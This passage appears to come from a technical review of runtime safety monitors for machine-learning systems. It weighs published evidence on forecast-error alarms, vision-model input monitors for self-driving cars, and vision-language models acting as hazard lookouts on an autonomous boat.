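For example, the window 3, 5, 3, 5 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so its standardised form is −1, 1, −1, 1. If g predicts −1, the forecast is 1 × (−1) + 4 = 3. With a = 2 and b = 10, the window becomes 16, 20, 16, 20, with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 2. Its standardised form is the same, so g predicts −1 again and the forecast is 2 × (−1) + 18 = 16, which equals 2 × 3 + 10.

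Bishi and colleagues checked this on the released models. Doubling a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to every reading changed its error by 0.78%, which they attribute to rounding. TimesFM standardises slightly differently, but its deviations were below one part in a million.

If a new regime adds b to both the window and the values that follow it, the forecast also shifts by b and its error stays the same. The Wasserstein-1 distance, however, equals the absolute value of b, so it can grow without limit with no change in forecast error.

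This explains why a large shift can be harmless, but it doesn't explain the failure on weekend traffic, where the shift was small. Bishi and colleagues also computed the distances on standardised windows, which removes differences in level, and the correlations were still negative. A more likely reason the measures missed the weekend failure is that they don't take order in time into account.

Standardising each window separately greatly helps a model that must work at many sites. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, trained the same network with different kinds of scaling and tested it on customers and dates it had not seen. For day-ahead electricity use, the mean squared error was 23.55 with one fixed scale for all the data and 0.59 with a separate scale for each window. On a road traffic dataset, however, separate scales raised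 the error by 12% to 18%.

Berthelier and colleagues point out that the level, which standardisation discards, can help predict what comes next. For example, a tank might fill by 1 cm a minute and overflow at 200 cm. After standardisation, a rise from 100 to 110 cm looks the same as one from 190 to 200 cm, but the level will keep rising only in the first case.

### A pressure that doubles and stays there

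None of these studies tested an alarm, but a consequence for alarms follows directly from the equation. Suppose a pump's pressure normally alternates between 3 and 5 bar, and a fault makes it alternate between 6 and 10. The forecasts will be wrong only until the new readings fill the window. The standardised window is then −1, 1, −1, 1 again, and the network produces the same output as it did for the healthy pump.

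The fault doubles both the width of the prediction interval and any gap between the interval and the reading. An anomaly score that divides the gap by the width therefore does not change. A score based on the raw error would double, but if the fault had simply added 4 bar to every reading, even the raw error would not change.

This limit is stricter than the absorption of faults in the water treatment plant, where better training might in principle have helped. Here the network receives identical input in both cases, so training cannot teach it to tell them apart. Adding a flow sensor would not restore the lost level either, because Chronos-2 standardises each series separately.

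A second alarm with a fixed limit on the raw pressure would help, as it would with slow faults. Another remedy is to standardise with fixed values. *LEAP* (2026) describes an anomaly detector that does this, using each channel's mean and scale from an initial training period, because "Per-window scaling can also erase sustained level shifts".

A distance computed on raw readings would also be useful here. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the old and new pressures is 4 bar, and it would stay there while the fault lasted. This distance indicates little about whether the forecaster is working, but it can reveal a change in the pump that the forecaster cannot.

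### Why Saturdays went wrong

The San Diego failure occurred almost entirely on Saturdays. Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays but only 2% higher on Sundays. TimesFM's was 34% higher on Saturdays and 10% lower on Sundays.

The length of the context window is a likely explanation, though Bishi and colleagues did not test it. At one reading every 15 minutes, the window's 512 readings cover five days and eight hours, while a full week takes 672. On a Saturday, the window never included the previous Saturday. From eight in the morning, it included nothing from the previous weekend, so the natural forecast was another weekday. By Sunday, it included all of Saturday.

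The failure also grew with the forecast horizon, reaching 51% for Chronos-2 at three hours ahead, where the latest readings are least informative. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues recommend pretrained models especially for stable forecasts over long horizons with little tuning, but they base this on average errors. In San Diego, Chronos-2 also had a lower average error over the whole test period than the historical average (21.70 vehicles per 15 minutes against 27.93), but the historical average was more accurate on weekends.

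The set-up may therefore explain some of the failure. Chronos-2's longest window would cover about 12 weeks of the San Diego data, and the model can also take the day of the week as an input. Bishi and colleagues used neither option, so we don't know how much of the failure would remain if they had.

### Attempts to repair the weekend forecasts

Bishi and colleagues tried several other repairs:

| Weekend forecaster in San Diego | Mean error (vehicles per 15 minutes) |
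|---|---|
| Chronos-2, unchanged | 26.14 |
| Chronos-2 with test-time adaptation | 27.80 |
| Chronos-2 with a 48-hour window | 26.80 |
| Chronos-2 with a 24-hour window | 29.76 |
| TimesFM, unchanged | 23.82 |
| TimesFM with a 48-hour window | 23.11 |
| TimesFM with a 24-hour window | 33.15 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on weekdays only | 24.67 |
| Model chosen by calendar | 21.57 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on all days | 16.21 |
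| Graph WaveNet, trained on weekends only | 15.60 |

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model during use, based on the data it receives. Here, a small set of added weights changed slightly with each context window, without using future values. Bishi and colleagues had predicted that this adaptation would remove at least 10% of the weekend degradation. It reduced Chronos-2's pinball loss by 13.1% on weekdays but raised it by 8.3% on weekends. The added weights' starting values came from weekday data, which may be why only weekday forecasts improved.

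Other methods of correcting a pretrained model during use have done better on some datasets. *Learning the Context of Errors* (2026) reports that an online correction lowered the error of five pretrained forecasters by an average of 12% to 13% on two sets of 15-minute readings from electricity transformers, but made almost no difference on one of the hourly sets.

*RACE* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) corrected the forecasts of four pretrained models using the errors each model had made on similar stretches of related series. Average accuracy improved for both blood glucose and computing workloads, most where the original forecasts were worst. But a correction can make a good forecast worse, so the method uses a small classifier, trained on data from the same field, to determine when to apply one.

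The experiments with Graph WaveNet, a network trained on the San Diego data, show most clearly that weekend error depended on whether the training data included weekends. Trained on weekdays alone, the network did slightly worse than an unchanged TimesFM. To rule out a shortage of data as the cause, Bishi and colleagues trained it on two samples of equal size. Its weekend error was 29.27 with the weekday-only sample and 15.35 with a random mix of all days.

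The weekday-trained Graph WaveNet was also given the per-window standardisation that pretrained models use. The gap between its weekday and weekend errors narrowed from 43% to 26%, but its weekend error rose to 27.85. These figures imply that the gap narrowed because its weekday forecasts got worse, which is a reason to be wary of judging a monitor by its degradation alone.

The most practical way to improve on the pretrained models' forecasts was to use different forecasters on weekdays and weekends. Bishi and colleagues compared Chronos-2, TimesFM and the historical average on separate validation data and picked the best for each, which was Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends. This combination had an error of 20.46 over the whole test period, lower than either pretrained model alone but higher than the 18.50 of Graph WaveNet trained on all days.

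A finer division might do even better, since Chronos-2 was nearly as accurate on Sundays as on weekdays. But the choice has to be made on local data. *The Complexity Router* (2026) reports that TimesFM 2.0 beat a tuned decision-tree model on a road traffic dataset, while the newer TimesFM 2.5 lost to it.

An operator needs data from a few past weekends to compute the historical average and compare the candidates, which is probably less data than it takes to train a good local network. But the operator can tell from a calendar only that it is Saturday, not that traffic has broken down or a pump is failing.

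### Where distance does track error

Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about distances in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*. They trained two forecasters, Lag-Llama and PatchTST, from scratch on one dataset at a time and tested them on 30. For the two training datasets they highlight, one of traffic and one of electricity use, a test dataset's distance from the training data correlated with the model's loss at above 0.60.

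Their distance takes account of order in time. They cut each dataset into samples of 48 steps and summarise them by a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the values at different steps vary together. The distance d between two datasets is given by

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂))

A series that switches between 100 and 200 at every step has the same distribution of values as one that switches every 24 steps. The three measures used on the traffic data would not distinguish the two series, even though their covariances differ greatly.

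Bishi and colleagues suggest that distance works across datasets because datasets differ greatly in level and scale. This can only be part of the explanation, because Chen and colleagues first rescaled every dataset to run from 0 to 1, which removes much of that difference.

A more important reason may be that the two measurements started from different data. Chen and colleagues measured distance from the model's training data, so a large distance meant that the test data were unfamiliar to the model. The San Diego comparison measured distance from weekdays to weekends, but neither pretrained model had learned from San Diego's weekdays in particular. The two results can both hold if error depends on how far the test data are from what the model has learned, rather than on the distance between two local traffic patterns.

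An operator could rarely use the first kind of distance, because a foundation model's training data are a large mixture and it is unclear which part to measure from. The relation between distance and error is also unreliable; the correlation was negative when Chen and colleagues trained Lag-Llama on hourly Uber trips.

### Checking the forecasts against what happens

A forecaster's mistakes become visible soon after it makes them, so an operator can measure error directly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back, Correct Forward*, point out that the operator need not wait until the whole forecast period has passed. In San Diego, an operator could use a noon reading to check the 12 forecasts made every 15 minutes from 9:00 to 11:45. Yang and colleagues use such errors to correct the next forecast, and apply the correction only as strongly as its performance on later data justifies.

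For a safety monitor, a large forecast error may mean that the forecaster has failed or that the road has become dangerous. Larger errors on Saturdays would also multiply false alarms, as the pump's larger errors did in winter. If errors are normally distributed and the threshold is set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate on weekdays, errors 67% larger on Saturdays would cause nearly five false alarms per sensor every Saturday.

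Running the historical average alongside the pretrained model could help show whether an error comes from the model or from unusual conditions on the road. The model is the more likely cause if only its forecast is wrong, and road conditions are probably the cause if both forecasts are wrong. Bishi and colleagues recommend comparing models within each known regime, but they did not test this as an alarm.

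Another approach uses disagreement between models, which can be measured without knowing the outcome. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, sample many slightly different versions of a classifier's last layer and measure how often their answers differ from the original's. The method raises an alarm if the disagreement exceeds nearly all the values seen on familiar data, so a shift that doesn't change the answers should not trigger it. They tested this on medical records and images, with classifiers whose last layer they had trained for the purpose. A frozen forecaster would need a substitute, such as the disagreement between Chronos-2 and TimesFM, which would miss any failure in which both models make the same mistake.

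## Recognising unfamiliar road scenes with pretrained vision models

A traffic forecaster's errors can be measured within minutes, but nobody in a moving car can tell its camera software that it has just missed a pedestrian. Engineers therefore look for images unlike those the software was trained on, which it may handle badly. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan et al., 2025) tests how well pretrained vision models can detect such images.

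### From an image to an anomaly score

The monitor needs a set of reference images. Keser and colleagues mostly used the training images of Cityscapes, which show German street scenes. The car's perception network, which interprets the camera images, was trained on the same set. A frozen vision model turns each reference image into an embedding of 512 to 1,536 numbers. A much simpler model then learns how these embeddings are distributed and scores each new image by how unlikely its embedding is. The monitor does not need access to the perception network.

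The simplest of the five scoring methods measures the angle between the new embedding and the average reference embedding. The most elaborate is a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible function g that reshapes the reference embeddings into a standard bell curve. The log density of a new embedding f is then

log p(f) = log N(g(f)) + log |det J(f)|

where N is the density of the bell curve and J is the matrix of derivatives of g. Suppose an embedding were a single number that averages 10 on ordinary roads, with a standard deviation of 2. The flow would learn g(f) = (f − 10)/2, whose derivative is 1/2. An image with f = 10 gets a log density of −1.6, and one with f = 16 gets −6.1, which makes it about 90 times less likely.

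A flow can also represent several separate groups, such as open streets and tunnels, whereas an average embedding would fall between them and describe neither.

### What the monitors caught

Keser and colleagues compared four families of vision models. CLIP learned from 400 million images with captions, and DINO and DINOv2 learned from images alone. Grounding DINO learned to find objects described in text. The table gives the miss rate for one version of each, using a flow and a threshold that raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary images:

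| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on German roads | 16% | 37% | 59% | 46% |
| Objects added by computer | 2% | 43% | 65% | 69% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 52% | 83% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 9% | 54% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 47% | 33% | 80% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 35% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 27% | 31% |
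| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 34% | 28% |
| Indian roads | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

Grounding DINO did best overall. It caught every image with artificial drops on the lens but missed about a third of the images with light fog or real rain. The real-rain images mostly show wet roads after a shower. DINOv2 did poorly even though its pretraining data included Cityscapes and the real-weather images, so prior exposure to the test images does not explain the good results.

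The scoring method mattered as much as the vision model. Grounding DINO missed 82% of the computer-added objects when scoring used the average embedding, and 2% when it used a flow.

Seven earlier detectors computed their scores from a perception network trained on Cityscapes. In four of the tests, six of them missed between 60% and 99% of the unfamiliar images. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, note that most such detectors are tied to image classification, which may be why these six did badly on a network that labels every pixel. The seventh, GradNorm, missed only 6% of the dense fog images and none of the artificial rain images, but 94% of the added objects. A small CLIP model with the same architecture as the perception network missed about half of the dense fog images, so a pretrained embedding is not always better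 than an older detector.

The headline results are probably optimistic. Keser and colleagues tried 19 vision models with five scoring methods and highlighted the combinations that did best on the test images, but an operator has to choose one before seeing the hazards. Some tests were also easy. In the Indian test, every ordinary image came from Germany and every unfamiliar one from India, so differences in cameras or road surfaces alone could have separated them. The real-weather test is stricter because it pairs bad-weather images with clear ones from the same places.

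*AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, tested eight anomaly detectors on simulated roads with obstacles. One of them, PatchCore, had an AUROC of 0.99 for deciding whether an image contained an obstacle, but an AUPRC between 0.02 and 0.09 for marking the obstacle's pixels. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to its disregard for position in the image. PatchCore may also have been responding partly to something other than the obstacle, which is another reason to check what a monitor is reacting to.

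A 5% false-alarm rate is also far too high for a car. Grounding DINO processed about 16 images a second on a data-centre GPU, so a 5% rate would produce around 49 false alarms a minute.

### Ordinary objects in odd combinations

A single embedding for the whole image may not reflect a small anomaly. Drivers have reported Teslas that mistook traffic lights carried on a truck for working ones, or braked for a stop sign printed on a billboard. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) recreated these situations in the driving simulator CARLA and searched the images for them one region at a time.

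DINOv2 embeds 256 patches of each image, and the monitor compares each patch with its nearest match among scenes the car had handled safely. A patch without a close match counts as anomalous. In another version, two other pretrained models find and outline the objects, and the monitor averages the patch embeddings within each outline. Both versions can discard very small anomalous areas, which are often noise. For comparison, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, judged the same images in words.

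| Monitor | False alarms, all scenes | Caught, all scenes | Lights on trucks | Signs on billboards | Strange objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, filtered | 36% | 36% | 37% | 4% | 57% |
| Outlined objects, filtered | 17% | 44% | 54% | 17% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 33% | 30% | 12% | 62% |

Ronecker and colleagues call the object version comparable to GPT-4o because its F1 was 0.51 against GPT-4o's 0.47. But the object version raised nearly six times as many false alarms, a difference that has little effect on F1 when anomalies are as common as they were in this test. The object version does have the advantage of showing where the anomaly is.

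The patch version did best on objects that were missing from the safe scenes. It was unlikely to flag the billboard, because the safe scenes already contained billboards and every patch had a reasonable match. In one image it flagged a Cybertruck, a model of truck absent from the safe scenes, but not the traffic light the truck was carrying. The best threshold also differed between situations, and an operator cannot know in advance which situation will occur.

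*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that closeness between embeddings may not match the distinctions a monitor has to make. For example, a stop sign on a pole and one on a billboard look alike but call for opposite actions.

### Unfamiliar images and harmful ones

A monitor that recognised every unfamiliar image might still be poor at identifying danger. Schmidt and colleagues point out that one published scheme classifies traffic jams as anomalies, although some commercial self-driving systems operate only in traffic jams.

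The Indian images show the same difficulty. At the 5% threshold, the Grounding DINO monitor would reject all of them, yet a perception network trained on German streets still worked on them to some extent. The regions it labelled overlapped with the true ones with a score of 43.6 out of 100. When Keser and colleagues kept only the half of the images most like the German ones, the score rose to 46.9, and with the most similar quarter it reached 49.4. Unfamiliarity was therefore somewhat related to error, but discarding three-quarters of the images raised the score by less than six points. The test also assumed a perfect fallback for the discarded images.

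Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested more directly whether unfamiliarity predicts failure. They labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, missed any person in it. On everyday photographs similar to YOLOv8's training data, three standard measures of unfamiliarity had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.54 for identifying unsafe images, hardly better than guessing. On drawings, paintings, bad weather and other unfamiliar material, the best of the three reached 0.69. Unfamiliarity therefore helps somewhat to predict failures when conditions change, but it does not explain why a detector overlooks a half-hidden person on an ordinary street.

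### Training on the detector's own misses

They instead train the monitor on those misses. One small network converts the detector's internal features for a photograph into a list of 64 numbers, and another does the same with a DINO embedding of that photograph. Training makes the two lists point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone and in different directions when it has missed someone. The monitor raises an alarm if the cosine of the angle between them falls below 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly at right angles, with a cosine close to zero, so an input that neither model can handle should trigger an alarm by default.

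At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% without a monitor. With a monitor based on how unfamiliar the DINO embedding was, much like those of Keser and colleagues, the detector found only 65.2%.

The monitor rejects photographs in which the detector has probably missed people, but it does not find those people. The figures imply that at least 24% of all the people were in rejected photographs, a minimum that assumes the detector found none of them there. The real share is probably much higher. A car would need a safe response each time the monitor rejected an image, and the detector would still miss about 15% of the people in the accepted photographs.

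The gain also shrank in new conditions. With the threshold unchanged, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4% in bad weather, and from 29.1% to 34.2% on average across six kinds of unfamiliar image. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new visual domains as well, but its results contradict this.

Labelling the photographs takes the most work. Zimmermann and colleagues used 64,115 photographs with 262,465 outlined people, and kept a tenth of the photographs for setting the threshold. At a minute per photograph, labelling them would take more than 1,000 hours. They did not test how well the method works with fewer photographs. If the operator replaces the detector, the outlines remain useful, but someone has to find which people the new detector misses and retrain the monitor.

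It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the foundation model, because none of their reported comparisons removes only that model. Detectors' own features can be informative by themselves. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) used only these features to predict missed vehicles and people in two collections of real road images, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.91. Its monitor also needed labelled images from each collection.

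### Three questions a monitor can answer

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that are often confused in monitoring: whether the system is within its intended conditions, whether the input is unlike the training data, and whether the model is behaving abnormally. The embedding monitors for road scenes address the second question, while the monitor trained on missed people addresses the third because it reads the detector's internal features.

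Dario and colleagues built one monitor for each question and tested the monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against a written range. The input monitor checked four simple image properties, including brightness and the amount of edges, and did not use a pretrained embedding. The model monitor checked whether the network's internal values for each reported runway fell within ranges seen during correct detections.

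The network made an error on 20% of 2,212 simulated images. The conditions monitor caught 23% of these errors, and the input and model monitors caught about 20% each. But the conditions monitor also rejected 20% of the images the network handled correctly, and the input monitor rejected 19%, so these two predicted errors barely better than random alarms would. The model monitor rejected only 8% of the correctly handled images. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correctly handled images.

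Besides predicting errors, the conditions monitor is meant to detect when an aircraft is outside its approved approach path, where it should not rely on the network even if the network happens to be right. The conditions were hard to write down. Only 64% of the dataset's original training images met them.

Dario and colleagues then degraded the same test images. The conditions monitor could not detect this, because the aircraft's position and angle had not changed. The percentages for the other two, worked out from the published results, show very different failures:

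| Test images | Images with an error | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct images rejected | Model monitor: errors caught | Model monitor: correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

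The input monitor detected fog but did not identify which foggy images would cause an error. Fog raised the error rate by only six points, so rejecting most foggy images discarded many usable ones for a modest benefit. Under strong noise, rejecting everything was the right response because the network failed on most images. Frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate but apparently changed the four image properties too little to trigger many alarms. A good embedding might do better on frosted blur, but nobody has yet tried one in this experiment.

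The model monitor was least useful under strong noise, when the network failed most often, probably because it checks only the runways the network detects. If the noise hides the runway completely, the network detects nothing and the monitor has nothing to check.

### What a new site still has to supply

A new site can use a pretrained embedding instead of training a vision model, and the monitor needs no recordings of accidents. It may not need expensive hardware either. In tests by Genilotti and colleagues, the smallest version of one detector took up 38 megabytes and processed an image in 19 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

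The site still needs reference images, and further ordinary images to set the threshold. This is also true of newer designs. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) describes a detector that uses frozen DINOv2 or DINOv3 embeddings and ranks its score against those of ordinary patches of the same class, such as road or vehicle, so someone has to provide those patches.

A camera produces images quickly, but many are nearly identical. In about ten minutes, a car recording 16 images a second could collect the 9,999 needed for a conformal false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, perhaps without leaving one street. Ronecker and colleagues therefore set their threshold by comparing each simulated drive only with other drives, and Dario and colleagues kept images of the same runway together when they split their data. A site needs many separate drives, in all the weather the monitor should accept.

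The choice of reference images also determines what the monitor can detect. Keser and colleagues used the perception network's training images, so a high score meant a scene was new to the network. If the supplier does not share those images, the operator has to use local ones. In a city full of auto-rickshaws, the monitor would then treat them as normal even if the network's training images included none.

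## A vision-language model watching for hazards on an autonomous ship

A vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, may correctly interpret a small blue and white flag on a buoy as a sign that divers are in the water. An embedding distance can show only that the harbour view is unusual. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested whether off-the-shelf vision-language models could choose a manoeuvre that would keep a small autonomous boat safe until a person took over.

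The approach comes from work on self-driving cars. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) turned each camera view into a written description and had a language model look for anything that might mislead the car, such as traffic lights carried on a truck. Querying a large model about every image is slow and takes a lot of computation. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) therefore added a fast check that compares each scene's embedding with those of earlier, ordinary scenes and calls the slow model only if the distance is too large. If the slow model judges the anomaly harmless, the car carries on as before.

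### From the alert to the joystick

The boat, milliAmpere, is five metres long and normally travels at 2 knots, with an operator supervising it from a control room on shore. The 2024 draft of the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships requires such a vessel to detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for, enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to take control at any time. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that an operator needs more than 20 seconds to take control of an inland vessel, and surveys suggesting that it can take minutes on a merchant ship. Their system, Semantic Lookout, is meant to keep the boat safe until then.

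A fast check raises the alert when an image's anomaly score exceeds a threshold. GPT-4o describes the camera image in one sentence, and another model turns the sentence into an embedding. The anomaly score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between this embedding and the closest one from 1,000 ordinary scenes. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of those ordinary scenes would score above it.

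After an alert, a separate program finds the water in a single camera image and draws up to 15 numbered straight paths on it, keeping each at least 40 pixels from anything that is not water. The vision-language model receives this image with written instructions. It describes in a few words what it sees, why that matters and what to do, then chooses a path or 0, which means holding position, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The instructions advise holding position when in doubt. The boat also holds position if the answer is invalid or does not arrive in time, or if the program finds no safe path.

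The boat follows the chosen path at 1 knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears. The model does not choose again, even if the scene changes. When the operator moves the joystick, the boat combines the two commands:

force = (1 − α) × autopilot + (0.5 + 0.5α) × joystick

Here α rises from 0 to 1 during the handover. At first the autopilot's command counts in full and the joystick's counts only half, although Christensen and colleagues call the override immediate. If the two commands are equal and opposite, the operator's outweighs the autopilot's only once α passes 1/3.

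In a test, the fast check caught all ten hazards that Christensen and colleagues had edited into images, including a burning dock and floating containers. It raised false alarms on about 4% of 100 ordinary images. With only ten hazards, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The check handles one image every one or two seconds, so a 4% false-alarm rate would mean one or two false alarms a minute, probably in clusters because successive images are similar. The ordinary images came from a public collection of ship photographs, so a real vessel would need images from its own waters.

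Unlike the slow model in Sinha and colleagues' system, the one on the boat cannot dismiss an alert. Every false alarm would therefore stop or divert the boat and call the operator, who might be supervising several other vessels.

### Forty harbour scenes

The evidence on the slow model comes mainly from 40 images of one sheltered harbour, ten for each of four hazards. The images of a diver's flag and of a person in the water are real. For fires and warning signs, Christensen and colleagues used an image generator to add the hazard to real photographs. Every image contains a hazard, so the test cannot measure how often a model would report a hazard when there is none.

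They tested ten models in 21 configurations, three times on each image. GPT-5 then graded the written answers against descriptions by people, without seeing the images or knowing which company's model had written each answer. Recognising the hazard counted for half of the score, and explaining the danger and proposing a sensible action for a quarter each. These configurations had the best combinations of speed and score:

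| Model and reasoning level | Seconds per answer | All scenes | Fire | Signs | Person in water | Diver's flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 | 0.830 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 7.1 | 0.833 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5, low | 17.2 | 0.845 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5, medium | 30.0 | 0.866 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5, high | 59.2 | 0.866 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

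Waiting a minute instead of six seconds noticeably improved the score only for the diver's flag. This hazard also most requires a model to know what an object means, and it had the lowest scores by far. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.93 on fires but 0.07 on flags.

Models often mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy or marker. Some still recommended slowing down or keeping clear. That advice is reasonable almost anywhere in a harbour, so an answer could look sensible even when the model had missed the hazard. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the flag may be rare in training data. They had also mounted it on a blue buoy, which is unusual.

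### Choosing a path

Models found it harder to choose a good path than to describe the scene. At least 11 people looked at each image and marked the paths they found acceptable, with holding position as one of the options. A choice counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them had marked it. Christensen and colleagues used the majority of each model's three answers, or holding position if all three differed. The table gives the number of acceptable choices:

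| Model or rule | Fire (of 10) | Signs (of 10) | Person in water (of 10) | Diver's flag (of 10) | Total (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low | 8 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 18 |
| Always hold position | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 18 |
| Always take the rightmost path | 5 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 20 |

GPT-5 did best overall, but its lead over the rightmost-path rule came entirely from the edited images. On the 20 real images, GPT-5 made 11 acceptable choices and the rule made 14. But GPT-5 picked one of the paths people liked best in six of the real images, compared with only one for the rule.

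GPT-4.1 described the hazards almost as well as GPT-5, but its results in every category match those of always holding position, so it probably held position in nearly every scene.

The 27 acceptable choices amount to 68%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 80%. The 68% may be optimistic, because GPT-5 at low reasoning was the best of 21 configurations on these same images. At medium and high reasoning, GPT-5 reached 58% and 55%. Instructions that encouraged the model to move lowered the rate from 68% to 59%.

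For the ten fire scenes, Christensen and colleagues simulated the boat following the path GPT-5 had chosen. After a minute, it was on average 3.5 metres further from the fire, though more than half of the total gain came from one scene. Keeping its course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer.

### Five runs on the water

Christensen and colleagues also tried the system on the real boat in five runs, all with a diver's flag. They raised the alert by hand, so these runs did not test the fast check. GPT-5 at medium reasoning took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and the boat began to follow it. In each run a person on shore then took over and brought the boat safely to a dock. In the run they describe in detail, the model recognised the flag and chose a path to the left of the buoy.

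The system was designed for a boat starting from rest. At its normal 2 knots, the boat would travel about 31 metres in 30 seconds and end up well past the start of the chosen path. A quick operator might also take over before the model had answered. The trial did not test this, because under the protocol participants came to the controls only after the boat had begun its manoeuvre.

A written explanation is one advantage of this kind of monitor, but participants found the text too long to read under pressure. Several were also unsure whether the boat was steering itself or only suggesting a course.

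### Structured questions about odd road scenes

A larger test on road images suggests that how the model is questioned can make a big difference. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, compared a plain yes-or-no question about whether a scene was anomalous with a structured method called SAVANT. The model first answers four separate queries, describing the street, the signs and barriers, the movable objects, and the weather and light. In a fifth query, it gets the image again with these descriptions and judges whether the scene is anomalous.

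They used about 1,000 real images, half of them anomalous. The false-alarm rates here follow from the published precision and recall:

| Model | Plain question: caught | Plain question: false alarms | SAVANT: caught | SAVANT: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62% | 16% | 90% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 64% | 14% | 78% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 53% | 29% | 74% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 48% | 39% | 53% | 35% |
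| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 29% | 29% | 30% | 40% |

The two strongest models caught many more anomalies with only slightly more false alarms. The 32-billion-parameter model also caught more, but mostly by raising more alarms. The two smallest models improved little or not at all.

Gemini's result may be inflated because the same model drafted the labels for the test images, though two people then reviewed and corrected those labels. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did not have this advantage, so its smaller gain is better evidence for the method. SAVANT is also slow. Gemini took 17.8 seconds per image with further tuning of its prompts, compared with 2.6 seconds for the plain question.

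Training worked better than prompting. Brusnicki and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on roughly 4,000 other images from the same collection. The fine-tuned model caught 91% of the anomalies with about 3% false alarms and answered in 0.08 seconds. An operator at a new site would first have to collect and label such images, and the model might do worse on images from elsewhere.

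Tests on known failures can also make the task too easy. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) collected 12 real scenes where automated cars had failed, such as when a car mistook waving flags for traffic lights. But they gave their object detector a list of phrases describing these anomalies in advance, which nobody could do for an unforeseen hazard.

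### The same answer every time

A monitor has to recognise hazards reliably, which accuracy on single answers does not measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

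These questions are general rather than about hazards at sea. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so it may overstate how often current models fail on easy images. But a small flag on a distant buoy may be harder to recognise than a steaming mug, so errors could be more common at sea. The figures therefore don't give an error rate for a ship, but they make it reasonable to ask how an error rate of a few per cent would affect a monitor.

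Suppose a model judges both safe and dangerous scenes correctly 97% of the time, and a monitor queries it every ten seconds. On a day without hazards, the monitor would make 8,640 checks and raise about 259 false alarms. If errors are independent, taking the majority of three answers at each check reduces this to about 23. If a real hazard stays in view for four independent checks, the chance that all four miss it is less than one in a million.

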